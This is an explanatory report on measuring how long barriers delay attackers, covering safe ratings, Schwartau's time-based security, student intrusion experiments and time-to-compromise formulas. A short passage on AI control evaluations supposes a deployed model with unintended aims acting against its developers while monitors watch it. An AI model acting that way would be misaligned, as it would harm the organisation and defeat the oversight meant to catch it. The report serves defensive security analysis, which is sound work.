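# Measuring how long security barriers delay an attacker: timed break-in tests, AI control evaluations and what they say about stronger AI models

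## What is protection time, and why measure it?

Protection time is how long a given attacker must work to get through a barrier. The idea comes from physical security, where nobody expects a lock or a wall to hold for ever. Computer security adopted it in the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to attacks by AI models. The usual example is a bank vault. Any vault can be opened with enough time and the right tools, so the bank needs it to hold until the police respond to an alarm. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organisation, grades vault doors by their protection time. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a retailer's guide, lists the grades as 15 minutes for a Class M door, 30 minutes for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3.

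Whether 15 minutes is a lot depends on how soon somebody comes.

### The condition P > D + R

The security writer Winn Schwartau turned this into a formula. Schwartau, in *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, dates the idea to 1996, to an evening in a Warsaw bar and a lot of napkins; a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), followed. Write P for protection time, D for detection time (how long defenders take to notice an attack) and R for reaction time (how long they then take to stop it). The defence works if

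P > D + R.

If the barrier causes no delay, P is zero and the intruder has unrestricted access for D + R, which Schwartau calls the exposure time, E.

His example is a jeweller's shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P = 0, and the sensors notice within a second, so D = 1. The alarm takes 20 seconds to call the police, who spend 20 seconds checking the call and another 20 sending a car, which arrives one to four minutes later. R is therefore 120 seconds and E is 121 if the car is close by, or 300 and 301 if it is at the far end of town. The jeweller should plan for 301 seconds, even though robbers who want to get away will plan for 121. If the stock is in a safe that holds for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, P exceeds D + R by almost ten minutes even with the slow car. But if the robbers cut the alarm line, D + R has no upper limit, and the safe only delays the loss.

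Schwartau allows 10 seconds to detect an attack on a computer network, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two to fix the problem. The total exposure is nine minutes and ten seconds, and he admits these figures are generous to his audiences. Notification alone can take 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

Schwartau set P to zero for networks because he saw no honest way to put a number on it. Administrators misconfigure their defences, new vulnerabilities appear daily, and a test result holds only for the moment of the test. Detection and reaction times are easier to measure. *Measure Your Security* describes the procedure: the tester plants something hostile, starts a clock, stops it when the alarm goes off, and repeats this to get a minimum, an average and a maximum.

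A defender can safely assume that every barrier has a protection time of zero, but then can't tell a good barrier from a bad one and has to rely entirely on detection and reaction. Timed break-in tests are an attempt to measure protection time instead.

### How testers rate a safe

Safe-makers have had such measurements for about a century; UL tested its first safe for burglary resistance in 1923. Two of its common classes are TL-15 and TL-30, where TL stands for tool-resistant. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) defines both by an attack on the door and front face. According to Safe and Vault Store, the testers try to open the door or make a hole of about six square inches. For TL-15 they may use hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and devices that apply pressure, and for TL-30 they may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The 15 or 30 minutes are net working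 time, so the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a specimen apart beforehand. More than fifty kinds of attack are known, and the testers usually try the two or three that seem most likely to work against that design.

The British equivalent, BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020), describes the attacker more explicitly. It rates a door or fence with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, fixes the tool kit and the number of attackers. Kit A simulates an opportunist with easily concealed tools, such as a screwdriver, a knife and some wire. Kit G, used by two people, includes a petrol chainsaw and 54-volt power tools. The number is the minimum delay in minutes: 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. So C5 means that one attacker with kit C needed at least five minutes. Testers study the drawings and choose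 the attack they think will give the lowest working time. Working time includes only the time a tester spends trying to change the specimen with a tool. Rests, tool changes and inspections don't count, though a separate limit applies to the whole session (30 minutes for a ten-minute rating).

A protection time is meaningful only if the attack is specified. The same door holds out longer against one thief with a screwdriver than against two with a grinder. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) defines the threat by the tools, the number of aggressors and the sophistication of the attack. For gun safes, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* sets the lowest level at five minutes against one technician using common hand tools, and the next at ten minutes against two technicians with carbide drills.

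The method of attack matters as much as the attacker. An American rule on storing controlled drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, asks for a safe that resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. The last figure is 120 times the first, for one steel box. (A man-minute is also a unit of effort and not of clock time. If two people can share the work perfectly, they get through ten man-minutes in five.)

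Ratings also leave out some attacks altogether. UL's vault-door classes don't cover explosives or the thermal lance, a burning steel pipe that cuts through metal and concrete. BRE Global's fence ratings give the minutes needed to get through a fence, and the standard doesn't cover climbing over or tunnelling under it. It is reasonable to limit what a test covers, but a burglar can still use the excluded methods, such as climbing a fence with a ladder.

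Within its scope, a rating is meant to be pessimistic about how long a barrier will hold. Counter Terror Business, a trade magazine, notes that the British standard assumes intruders with full knowledge of the product. JCK's *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, from the jewellery trade press, cites security experts who say a typical burglar could take three or four times as long as UL's testers. Safe and Vault Store says its own safecrackers often need one to eight hours, even with the right tools. Neither JCK nor Safe and Vault Store gives any data, and the store has a commercial interest because it sells safes. It is still plausible that real burglars take longer, because testers work in a laboratory with the product's plans and don't have to worry about being caught.

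A test result also becomes less pessimistic over time. UL reviews its listed products every seven years. In JCK, Steve Schmit, the engineer in charge of UL's safe tests, explains that criminals are getting smarter and their tools keep improving, so safes that have already passed need to be proven again.

### From safes to networks and AI models

In computer security, a red team is a group of people or, nowadays, AI models assigned to attack a system to test it. WTOP (2026), an American broadcaster, traces the practice to the US military's designated "enemy" teams in the Cold War. It also paraphrases the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation, partly to find out how well the defenders respond.

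In a penetration test, which is narrower, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and learn how easy they are to exploit. The UK government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, suggests that the owner may mark the testers' addresses as trustworthy so that staff don't mistake the testers for real intruders, unless the test is meant to assess reactions. A test run this way gives information about Schwartau's P but not about D or R.

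Either kind of test can take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes ranges that reproduce an organisation's local network along with a mock internet of web pages and email. As in laboratory tests of safes, testers can break in repeatedly and time each attempt without anything being stolen from a real owner.

With AI models, the attacker may already be inside. A company may give a model access to company code and servers, and the model may turn out to have aims its developers did not intend. An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model were trying to cause harm. Evaluators can't rely on the model to misbehave during the test, so a red team supplies the harmful behaviour. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's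 AI testing body, describes red teams that do this with stand-in models and simulated environments. One common safeguard is a monitor, a person or program that reviews the model's actions and flags suspicious ones. A monitor mainly affects D in the inequality. It is not obvious that control evaluations measure any delay, so that question needs separate treatment.

### Time to compromise

The usual measure of protection time in computer security is time to compromise, the measured or estimated time from the start of an attack to its success. It varies between attempts even when the network stays the same. Two equally skilled intruders will take different amounts of time to find a way in, and so will two runs of the same AI model. It therefore makes sense to treat time to compromise as a random variable.

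In an invented example, ten attempts on one network succeed after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15, 20 and 30 hours. The mean is 10 hours, the median (the midpoint of the ordered list) is 7, and the fastest is 1. Any of these could be used as P, but the choice matters. If the defenders need three and a half hours to notice and stop an attack, three of the ten intruders succeed before they can be stopped, so defenders who used the mean as P would wrongly conclude that they were comfortably safe.

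People who test safes deal with this by choosing the attack they expect to work soonest. That approach is right for a defender who can't accept a single loss. But the fastest time they find depends on how many people have tried, and an eleventh attempt might succeed in twenty minutes.

A more flexible description is the hazard rate: the chance per hour that an attack succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. The term comes from reliability engineering, the study of how long products last before they fail. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a statistics handbook, likens it to a speedometer reading, a rate at one instant that may be different at the next. If F(t) is the probability that the attack has succeeded by time t, and f(t) is the corresponding probability density, the hazard rate is

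h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant, λ. This is the exponential model, in which

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

with a mean of 1/λ and a median of about 0.69/λ. Set λ at 0.1 per hour, roughly a one-in-ten chance each hour, and the mean is 10 hours and the median 6.9. About 30% of attacks succeed within three and a half hours and 63% within the mean. (The ten invented attempts fit this closely because they were picked to.)

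A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. It implies that an intruder who has failed for twenty hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. This is wrong for a safe, because every minute of drilling leaves less steel and the hazard rate climbs. For an intruder who tries the easy tricks first, the rate may fall. NIST recommends the exponential model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. The model is also the natural place to start for intruders, because it has only one number to estimate. But attackers learn as they work, so anyone who uses it for them should have a reason to think the hazard rate is roughly flat.

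Most real tests also stop before every attacker has got in. A run that ends before the attacker succeeds is called a censored run, and it gives only a minimum time. If the testers stop the ten attempts at 12 hours, seven have succeeded, and the other three are known only to need more than 12 hours. The seven successes average 5 hours, half the true mean, so an analyst who discards the censored runs makes the barrier look much weaker than it is. Statisticians have methods that use both kinds of run.

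A TL-30 label can be read as the record of a few censored runs, in which skilled people attacked the safe for 30 minutes of working time and did not get in. They might have needed 31 minutes or six hours. NIST describes the general problem as a paradox, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability.

### A delay measured against one attacker

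Every figure so far applies to an attacker that somebody tested or at least specified, but a barrier in use will face others. This gap is tolerable for safes, because cutting tools improve over years, a seven-year review more or less keeps up, and a burglar is still a person with two hands who needs to rest. Net working time also leaves out pauses, such as changing a blade, during which the police keep driving, so the real delay is longer than the measured one. Software doesn't need to stop for a new blade, so the defender doesn't get that extra time. The gap is much harder to tolerate for AI models, because developers release a more capable one every few months, and the model that attacks a network next year may not exist when the network's owner runs the test.

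If a more capable attacker only did the same things faster, we could estimate its time to compromise without a new test. A model that worked five times as fast as another would take a fifth as long. Reliability engineers make a similar estimate when they run electronic parts hot to make them fail sooner, then multiply the failure times by a constant, the acceleration factor, to estimate the lifetime in normal use. According to NIST, this method works only where the higher stress produces the same failures sooner, and each way of failing has its own factor, so a single constant is unlikely to fit more than one of them. An attacker who drills the same hole five times as fast meets that condition. But a more capable attacker may instead find a way round the door, and then we can't use the time measured on the door to estimate how long the room will stay secure.

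The question is whether a delay measured against today's attackers puts any limit on what a more capable AI model could do, or only describes the people and models tested.

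## What have timed studies of human intruders found?

The best-known timed study of people breaking into a computer system comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. For *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) had 24 students attack a system in twelve pairs and record their hours. They found that the times between successful break-ins, or breaches, fitted the exponential model, but only for part of the process. A much larger data set is evidence against that model.

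### The Chalmers experiments

The method grew out of a pilot that Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran with two researchers from City University in London, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). They wanted to estimate the probability that a system would survive a given exposure, as reliability engineers already could for hardware. They measured exposure by the attacker's effort rather than by elapsed time, because a system's resistance can't be judged from hours when nobody is attacking it. In principle, effort includes the attacker's education, skill, experience and money as well as time. Nobody had a way to combine these, so the pilot used attackers of similar skill.

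Final-year master's students who spent their spare time on computers attacked a set of 22 Sun workstations and a file server, all in daily use. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. Each had to fill in one form before, during and after every attack and another at every breach. Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 sent in at least one form. Over seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. After five weeks there was so little activity that the experimenters announced a closing date to encourage more attacks.

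The hard part was recording breaches and effort consistently. Some students reported a two-step intrusion as one breach and others as two. Some announced an attack but sent no further reports, so their hours are unknown. An automatic log recorded more than 73,000 commands, but software had issued most of them, and students did part of their work on other computers. One program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations at once, which took about 528 machine-hours but hardly any human work. *Practical Experimentation as a Tool for Vulnerability Analysis and Security Evaluation*, a thesis from the same group, counts both processor time and working time as effort, but this leaves open how to convert one into the other.

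For the 1997 study Jonsson and Olovsson settled on group working time. Guard, Crossland and colleagues (2004), in *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected*, give the definition:

t(group) = t(A) + t(B) + t(A+B),

where the terms are the hours that partner A worked alone, that partner B worked alone, and that they worked together. Preparation counts as well as attacking. If A and B each work alone through the same three hours, group working time goes up by six.

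The Chalmers researchers deliberately chose students, explaining that "we did not want professional crackers who already knew about most weaknesses" (quoted by Guard and colleagues). Professionals would have shown them where to repair the system, but they wanted to know how long it would hold out against its normal users. UL's safe tests use skilled attackers instead. A skilled intruder would probably have needed less time than the Chalmers students did.

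### Three phases, one of them exponential

Jonsson and Olovsson divide an intruder's work into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Beginners in the learning phase rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck, according to the companion article *Security intrusion process* (1997). In the standard phase, intruders use existing methods and tools, and their chance of success is considerably higher. Once they have tried those, they have to invent new methods, and the chance drops again. In the terms used for safes and hardware, the hazard rate starts low, rises to a plateau and then falls.

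During the standard phase, the breaches looked statistically alike and the times between them looked exponentially distributed, as a constant hazard rate would produce. Jonsson is more cautious in *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, calling it "not improbable" that an exponential distribution can model this phase. That caution is justified because a statistical test with only twelve pairs has little power to rule the model out.

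The model also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that the wait for the sixth breach follows the same distribution as the wait for the second. Jonsson and Olovsson tested this and found no reason to reject it, but they named two other explanations whose effects might have been too small to show up in their sample. Such effects could also cancel out, since practice makes an intruder faster while using up the easy weaknesses makes the next breach slower. Guard and colleagues considered the sample too small for any substantial generalisation and planned a replication with more students, each working alone for 40 hours.

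Even if the exponential fit is right, it describes the time between breaches by people who have finished learning. The owner of a system mostly cares about the first breach, which a beginner reaches only after a learning phase. Some of the Chalmers students took very long to make their first breach, and some never did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner learns for 20 hours with no chance of success and then has a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour. The mean time to the first breach is 30 hours. An intruder who already knows the standard methods needs 10 hours on average against the same system, so two thirds of the beginner's delay comes from not knowing those methods. An AI model trained on the published literature of computer security would presumably skip most of the learning phase too.

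### Incidents on 260,000 computers

Hannes Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, used records of real intrusions instead of an experiment. The records cover every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Holm used them to check the common assumption that intrusions form a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant average rate and the times between them are exponentially distributed.

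The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the time between intrusions significantly better than the exponential did. A Pareto distribution, often used to model wealth, best fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion. Design World's *Army researchers discover strong burstiness in detection of cyber intrusions* describes a similar result from the US Army. For at least some of a security company's clients, the timing in incident reports clearly did not follow a Poisson process.

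Both distributions that Holm preferred have heavy tails, so very long times are much more common than under an exponential model. This makes the mean a poor guide. If the slowest of the ten invented break-ins took 3,000 hours instead of 30, the mean would jump from 10 hours to 307, while the median would stay at 7. The other nine times would be unchanged, but anyone who reported the mean would put the barrier's delay at almost two weeks.

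For a Pareto distribution the calculation is short. The chance that a computer is still uncompromised at time t is

(m / t)^α,

where m is the shortest possible time and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. With m at one day and α at 1.2 (again invented), the median is 1.8 days and the mean is 6, and 88% of the computers fall before the mean. Under an exponential model it would be 63%. If α is 1 or less there is no finite mean at all, and the average of the observed times tends to keep growing as more data come in.

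The hazard rate of a Pareto distribution is α/t, so it falls steadily. This can be consistent with the flat rate at Chalmers, because the hazard rate across a group of computers can fall even when each computer's own rate is constant. If half of a large group have a hazard rate of 0.1 per week and the other half 0.001, almost all the weaker computers will be compromised within a year, and the rate across the survivors will drop from about 0.05 per week to under 0.002. Jonsson and Olovsson studied one system under attack by similar people, whereas Holm pooled data from a quarter of a million computers with different users and attackers.

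Holm also found that the more often a computer had been compromised, the shorter the time to its next compromise. This is evidence against the stationarity that the Chalmers model assumes. Perhaps intruders leave something behind that helps the next one, or return to places where they have succeeded. The pattern could also come from pooling data across computers. A computer can only reach its tenth compromise within three years if the gaps between compromises are short, so the late gaps would come mostly from computers that were weak all along.

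### What penetration testers write down

Companies pay for many break-ins every year to learn what to repair, but these tests mostly don't supply the missing data. Iannacone and Bridges (2019) observe in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, a survey of ways to measure security, that red teaming and penetration testing produce lists of specific weaknesses and no quantified assessment.

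Researchers who compute a time usually compute the mean time to breach. Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, define it as the total time a red team spends breaking into a system divided by the number of breaches. This includes the time spent on censored runs as well as successful ones. If the ten invented attempts are stopped at 12 hours, the seven successes take a total of 35 hours and the three censored runs take 36. Dividing the combined 71 hours by seven breaches gives 10.1 hours, close to the true mean of 10.

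The figure came out well because those ten times roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the hazard rate changes during the work, the mean time to breach depends on when the testers stopped. It also depends on how they count breaches. Students in the pilot who recorded a two-step intrusion as two breaches would get half the mean time to breach of those who recorded it as one, for identical work. A team that never gets in has no breaches to divide by, so its working time gives only a minimum for the mean.

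In *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024) of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin say that testers usually stop when the money or the schedule runs out. They analysed their own red team's records to find a better stopping rule. In one large test of a defence system, the team made 153 findings in the first week and fewer in each of the next two, with surges in weeks 4 and 8. It reached 80% of its findings by week 13 and 90% by week 16 of 26. The last 10%, 134 findings, cost ten times as much as the first 134. They suggest fitting a curve to the findings from the early weeks and stopping at a predicted 90% of the total.

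That is sensible advice about budgets, but the percentages cover only the weaknesses this team found in 26 weeks, and nobody knows how many it missed. Lardieri and colleagues warn that critical risks regularly turn up late. An intruder may also need only one weakness, not 90% of those the team found, and could find it on the first morning or in week 20.

The length of these tests reflects the number of machines more than the strength of the barrier. As a rule of thumb, the team allows 0.12 weeks per machine for systems of fewer than 200 machines and 0.06 weeks for larger ones, so 100 machines take 12 weeks and 300 take 18. The rule is only approximate, since it gives about 24 weeks for 199 machines but about 12 for 201. The correlation between system size and test length comes from eight assessments. Some tests ended early because the system was so well hardened that nothing got through,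 and others because the planned attacks were easier to try than expected.

Dividing red-team hours by the number of testers also doesn't give the delay. Lardieri and colleagues found no statistical relation between team size and the number of findings in tests with 3 to 20 people, though they still recommend teams of 9 to 14.

### Three clocks

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the fact that they measure different times under similar names.

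Working time counts only the time when somebody is working on the attack. The Chalmers students logged it, and safe testers measure it too but exclude preparation. Calendar time runs from the day the attackers begin to the day they succeed, including planning, sleep and examinations, so it can be much longer. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a student intrusion project that lasts about four weeks and takes 40 to 80 hours of work. Four weeks is 672 hours, so the students worked for 6% to 12% of that time.

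Planning can make the whole attack take much longer. In a keynote talk, the computer scientist William Sanders presented the requirements for a military-style messaging system. It had to keep working under sustained attack by a top-grade red team with three months of planning, and to prevent 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. It also had to detect 99% of attacks within four hours, which would leave the defenders eight hours to react. This calculation leaves out the three months of planning, because attackers set off no alarms while they plan at home.

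Holm analysed the time between observed incidents, although the paper's title refers to "time required to compromise". This measure includes time when nobody is attacking and misses intrusions that nobody detects. A house with an unlocked door in a quiet village may go twenty years without a burglary, but its protection time is zero. Incident records can show an owner how often to expect incidents, but not how long a barrier holds once an intruder starts on it.

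Protection time is the time an attacker spends working on the target. To compare it with detection and reaction times, we have to convert it to elapsed time, starting from the first action that defenders could notice. Breaks during the attack then add to the protection time, but preparation elsewhere doesn't, and hours that two partners worked in parallel count only once. The Chalmers figures would need all of these corrections before anyone could use them as P in Schwartau's inequality.

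Logs of working time are hard to collect because someone has to recruit intruders, let them attack a system and trust them to record their time accurately. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) instead proposed a formula that uses a system's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill to estimate how long a break-in will take.

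## How is time to compromise estimated without a break-in?

In April 2005, McQueen and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much a set of repairs had improved the security of a small industrial control system. Testing had already finished, so they had no attacks to time. Their formula uses the attacker's skill and the number of known weaknesses to estimate the average time needed to take over one machine. It relies on the concept of an exploit, a program or procedure that takes advantage of one weakness.

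### Three ways into one machine

The attacker may already have an exploit that works. Let v be the number of known weaknesses on the machine, m the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k the number of known weaknesses in all software. If exploits fall at random across all known weaknesses, an average of vm/k of them will fit this machine, and the chance that at least one fits is

P1 = 1 − e^(−vm/k).

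Adapting and running a ready exploit takes t1, which is one day.

If no ready exploit fits, the attacker picks a known weakness at random and tries to find or write an exploit for it. Each try takes 5.8 days. Attackers at a given skill level can exploit only a fraction f of weaknesses, so the chance that all v of them are useless to the attacker is u = (1 − f)^v. Otherwise this route takes t2 = 5.8 E days, where E is the expected number of tries. McQueen and colleagues write E as a long sum, but when fv is a whole number above zero it simplifies to

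E = (v + 1) / (fv + 1).

An attacker who can't use any of the known weaknesses has to discover a new one, or wait until somebody else does. A new weakness turns up every 30.42 days on average, and it takes 1/f of them to produce one that this attacker can use. McQueen and colleagues subtract half an interval, because an attack starts on average midway between two discoveries, and add 5.8 days for the exploit:

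t3 = (1/f − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8.

The expected time to compromise, T, weights each duration by its probability:

T = t1 P1 + t2 (1 − P1)(1 − u) + t3 (1 − P1) u.

The half interval in t3 is a mistake. McQueen and colleagues assume that discoveries arrive at a constant random rate, so the average wait is a full interval whenever the attack starts. Half an interval would be right if discoveries came at regular intervals. Under their assumption, t3 should be 36.2 days when f = 1. They use 21.0 days, and so do the calculations below.

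### Where the constants come from

| Constant | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| k | 9,447 | Count of entries in ICAT, a public database of weaknesses |
| m | 50 (novice), 150 (beginner), 250 (intermediate), 450 (expert) | 50 easy exploits on one website; judgement for the rest |
| f | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 1.00 | One expert's judgement of 20 weaknesses |
| t1 | 1 day | Judgement, from two sources that disagree |
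| Time per try | 5.8 days | Industry data from 2004 |
| Time between new weaknesses | 30.42 days | Data from a 2005 study of operating systems |

McQueen and colleagues based t1 partly on the experiment with Chalmers students, from which they concluded that a pair needed about four hours per break-in. They weren't sure whether this meant four hours in total or four hours each. A security consultant had written that preparing an attack takes a few days. They "somewhat arbitrarily" set t1 to eight hours.

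To estimate f, the team's expert looked at 20 weaknesses and judged that a novice could exploit three of them. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 38%. That uncertainty alone means a novice's t3 could be anywhere from about 70 to 940 days.

The 5.8 days is the average time between the announcement of a weakness and the appearance of exploit code for it, so it measures how soon anyone publishes an exploit, not how long one attacker takes to write one. Both the 5.8 days and the 30.42 days are calendar time, whereas t1 is an eight-hour working day. T therefore adds calendar time to working time, which the timed studies had to keep separate.

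McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the values of m, and that the assumption of randomly scattered exploits is incorrect because attackers are far more likely to hold exploits for widely used software.

### A novice and an expert against 19 weaknesses

The weakest machine in the control system had 19 known weaknesses. With the published constants, the calculation goes as follows.

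| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| P1, chance of a ready exploit | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| E, expected tries | 5.2 | 1 |
| t2 | 30.1 days | 5.8 days |
| u, chance that no known weakness is usable | 0.046 | 0 |
| t3 | 193.4 days | 21.0 days |
| T | 34 days | 2.9 days |

For the expert, the third term is zero, so T is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8 = 2.9 days. For the novice, the three terms are about 0.1, 26 and 8 days, which add up to about 34 days. McQueen and colleagues also report 2.9 days for the expert, but they report 55.5 days for the novice, which doesn't follow from their constants. Their figures for the two middle levels, 13.2 and 6.5 days, are within a tenth of a day of what the constants give.

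Because T is a mean, a defender who used 2.9 days as P in Schwartau's inequality would overestimate the protection in most attacks. In three attacks out of five, the expert has a ready exploit and needs one day on average.

The repairs cut the number of known weaknesses on this machine from 19 to 11, which raises the expert's estimated time to 3.8 days. Removing all 19 would raise it to 21 days, with most of the increase coming from the last few fixes.

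### An attacker better than the expert

To represent a more capable attacker we would turn the skill setting up further, but most of it is already at its limit. The expert can exploit every weakness, so f is 1 and can't rise. E can't fall below one try, and u is already zero. What remains is

T = P1 + 5.8 (1 − P1),

in which only m, the stock of ready exploits, can still change. Doubling it to 900 brings the time for the machine with 19 weaknesses down from 2.9 days to 1.8. Ten times the expert's stock brings it to 1.0, and beyond that nothing happens, because P1 is practically 1 and t1 is fixed at a day. On a machine without known weaknesses m drops out altogether. The answer is then 21 days for the expert and for anyone better: 15.2 days of waiting and 5.8 of writing the exploit.

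These two minimums, one day and 21 days, reflect how fast people adapted exploits, published them and discovered new weaknesses around 2004, rather than any property of the machine. The formula would still give one day for an attacker who could adapt an exploit in ten minutes. Someone would have to time that attacker before putting ten minutes into the formula, and the estimate was supposed to make such timing unnecessary. The terms also may not all shrink by the same factor. Working ten times faster would shorten t1 and the time per try, but the 30.42 days depends on how often anyone finds a new weakness, and an attacker who is good at finding them could shorten it by much more or much less than a factor of ten.

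McQueen and colleagues discuss a cruder model in which any known weakness lets the attacker in, so fixing some weaknesses achieves nothing while one remains. They reject it as too pessimistic, though they see some merit in it for a highly skilled and determined attacker. Their own formula approaches this model as m grows, giving a time of one day if the machine has any known weakness and 21 days if it has none.

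### Adding up times along a route

An intruder usually has to get through several machines. An attack graph maps this process, with points for the stages of an attack and arrows for the steps between them. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counts more than 30 ways of modelling attacks and defences with graphs of this general kind. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) assigns a time to every arrow, adds up the times along each route from start to target, and takes the shortest total as the time to compromise the whole system.

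The target in their case was the unit that controls physical equipment. An expert needs one day for reconnaissance, 2.9 days to take over the machine with 19 weaknesses and two days to work out how to send false commands from there, for a total of 5.9 days. Only the 2.9 days comes from the formula. The last step takes two days for an expert, ten for an intermediate attacker, 60 for a beginner and 90 for a novice. McQueen and colleagues based these numbers on a research project at their laboratory and describe the fixed parts of the route as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". For a beginner, the fixed parts (reconnaissance and the last step) make up 61 of the 74 days.

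They then assume that risk is inversely proportional to time, so that the repairs reduce it by

R = 1 − (old time / new time).

For attacks on the control unit, R comes to between 2.6% and 13.9%, depending on skill, even though the repairs had removed 86% of the weaknesses found by the scanner. The beginner has the lowest figure, because the repairs don't affect those 61 days. (For the single machine, McQueen and colleagues report that the time to compromise rose by 13% to 30%. That range matches R. The times they print rise by 15% to 43%.)

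The shortest route can overestimate the delay, even though it is meant to give a pessimistic estimate. Suppose two routes each take ten hours on average, with a constant hazard rate, and the attacker can work on both at once. The first success then comes after five hours on average, but the shortest route on the graph is still ten hours. The estimate can also be too long when steps share a weakness, because an exploit that worked on one machine will probably work faster on the next. The graph also leaves out routes the analyst didn't think of, which may be faster.

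Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, adapted the method to larger networks. They divide the network into zones and describe the attacker's movements with a model that biologists use for predators, a Markov chain in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. They use this model to identify the likely routes and a modified version of the formula to estimate the time spent in each state. According to Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2022), in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, the modified version uses the average number of weaknesses per machine in a zone, replaces f with a skill indicator, and accounts for how often the owner reviews the network's access rules. Iannacone and Bridges report that it also has three skill levels instead of four.

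The zones make the calculation quicker, but averaging can hide a machine with many weaknesses. If nine machines in a zone have no known weaknesses and the tenth has 20, the average is two. With the original formula, an expert needs 5.4 days against two weaknesses and 2.9 days against 20, and an intruder would attack the tenth machine. Leversage and Byres report an interval, which is better than a single time but still depends on the skill levels the analyst enters.

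### Newer versions of the formula

Later authors have mostly kept the three processes and replaced the inputs. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes a version by Nzoukou and colleagues that links the times to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale for weaknesses. Analysts can look up these scores, which leaves less to guess, but they still have to supply a value for the attacker's skill.

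*The beta-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) identifies several mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original metric. According to Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, one of them concerns the expected number of tries. That term is certainly wrong when v, the number of known weaknesses, is small. For a machine with one known weakness, the published sum gives a novice 0.15 expected tries, but success takes at least one.

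Zieger and colleagues replace the four skill levels with a continuous scale and describe the attacker's skill by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between a lowest and a highest value. This removes the arbitrary jumps between levels such as "beginner" and "intermediate", and an owner who doesn't know who will attack can average over a range of skills. The scale still has an upper limit, though, which represents the best possible attacker. Zieger and colleagues also use CVSS data on each weakness, and calculate separate times for attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability and for attacks that run the intruder's own code.

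They say their version gives more realistic predictions than the original, and they base this on a vulnerability database that a national computer emergency team uses in its daily work. But a list of weaknesses doesn't record how long attacks took, so it is a weak test of predicted times.

Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated the original formula for industrial control systems. They set k at 2,740, the number of weaknesses in a database for that field, and adjusted t1 with CVSS scores. For m, they counted exploits in Metasploit, a widely used testing tool that ranks exploits by reliability, and assumed that novices can use only the most reliable ones. They took the time needed to write an exploit from a 2017 RAND Corporation report, which found that it usually takes between 6 and 37 days. They assigned 6 days to the expert and 37 to the novice, and spaced the other two skill levels evenly between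 them. In this version, unlike the original, more skilled attackers write exploits faster, but the expert's speed is still limited to the fast end of what people had managed by 2017.

The worked example is the screen operators use to run a plant, with ten known weaknesses of the relevant kind. An expert needs 5 days, an intermediate attacker 15, a beginner 97 and a novice 3,594, or almost ten years. About 3,580 of the novice's days come from the third term, because new weaknesses of this kind appear only every 322 days and a novice can use one in twenty.

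If the database lists no weaknesses for a component, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt use the average interval for the whole database, 3.21 days. A novice would then need about 100 days. Oddly, by this method a screen with ten known weaknesses would hold out against a novice 36 times as long as a screen with none.

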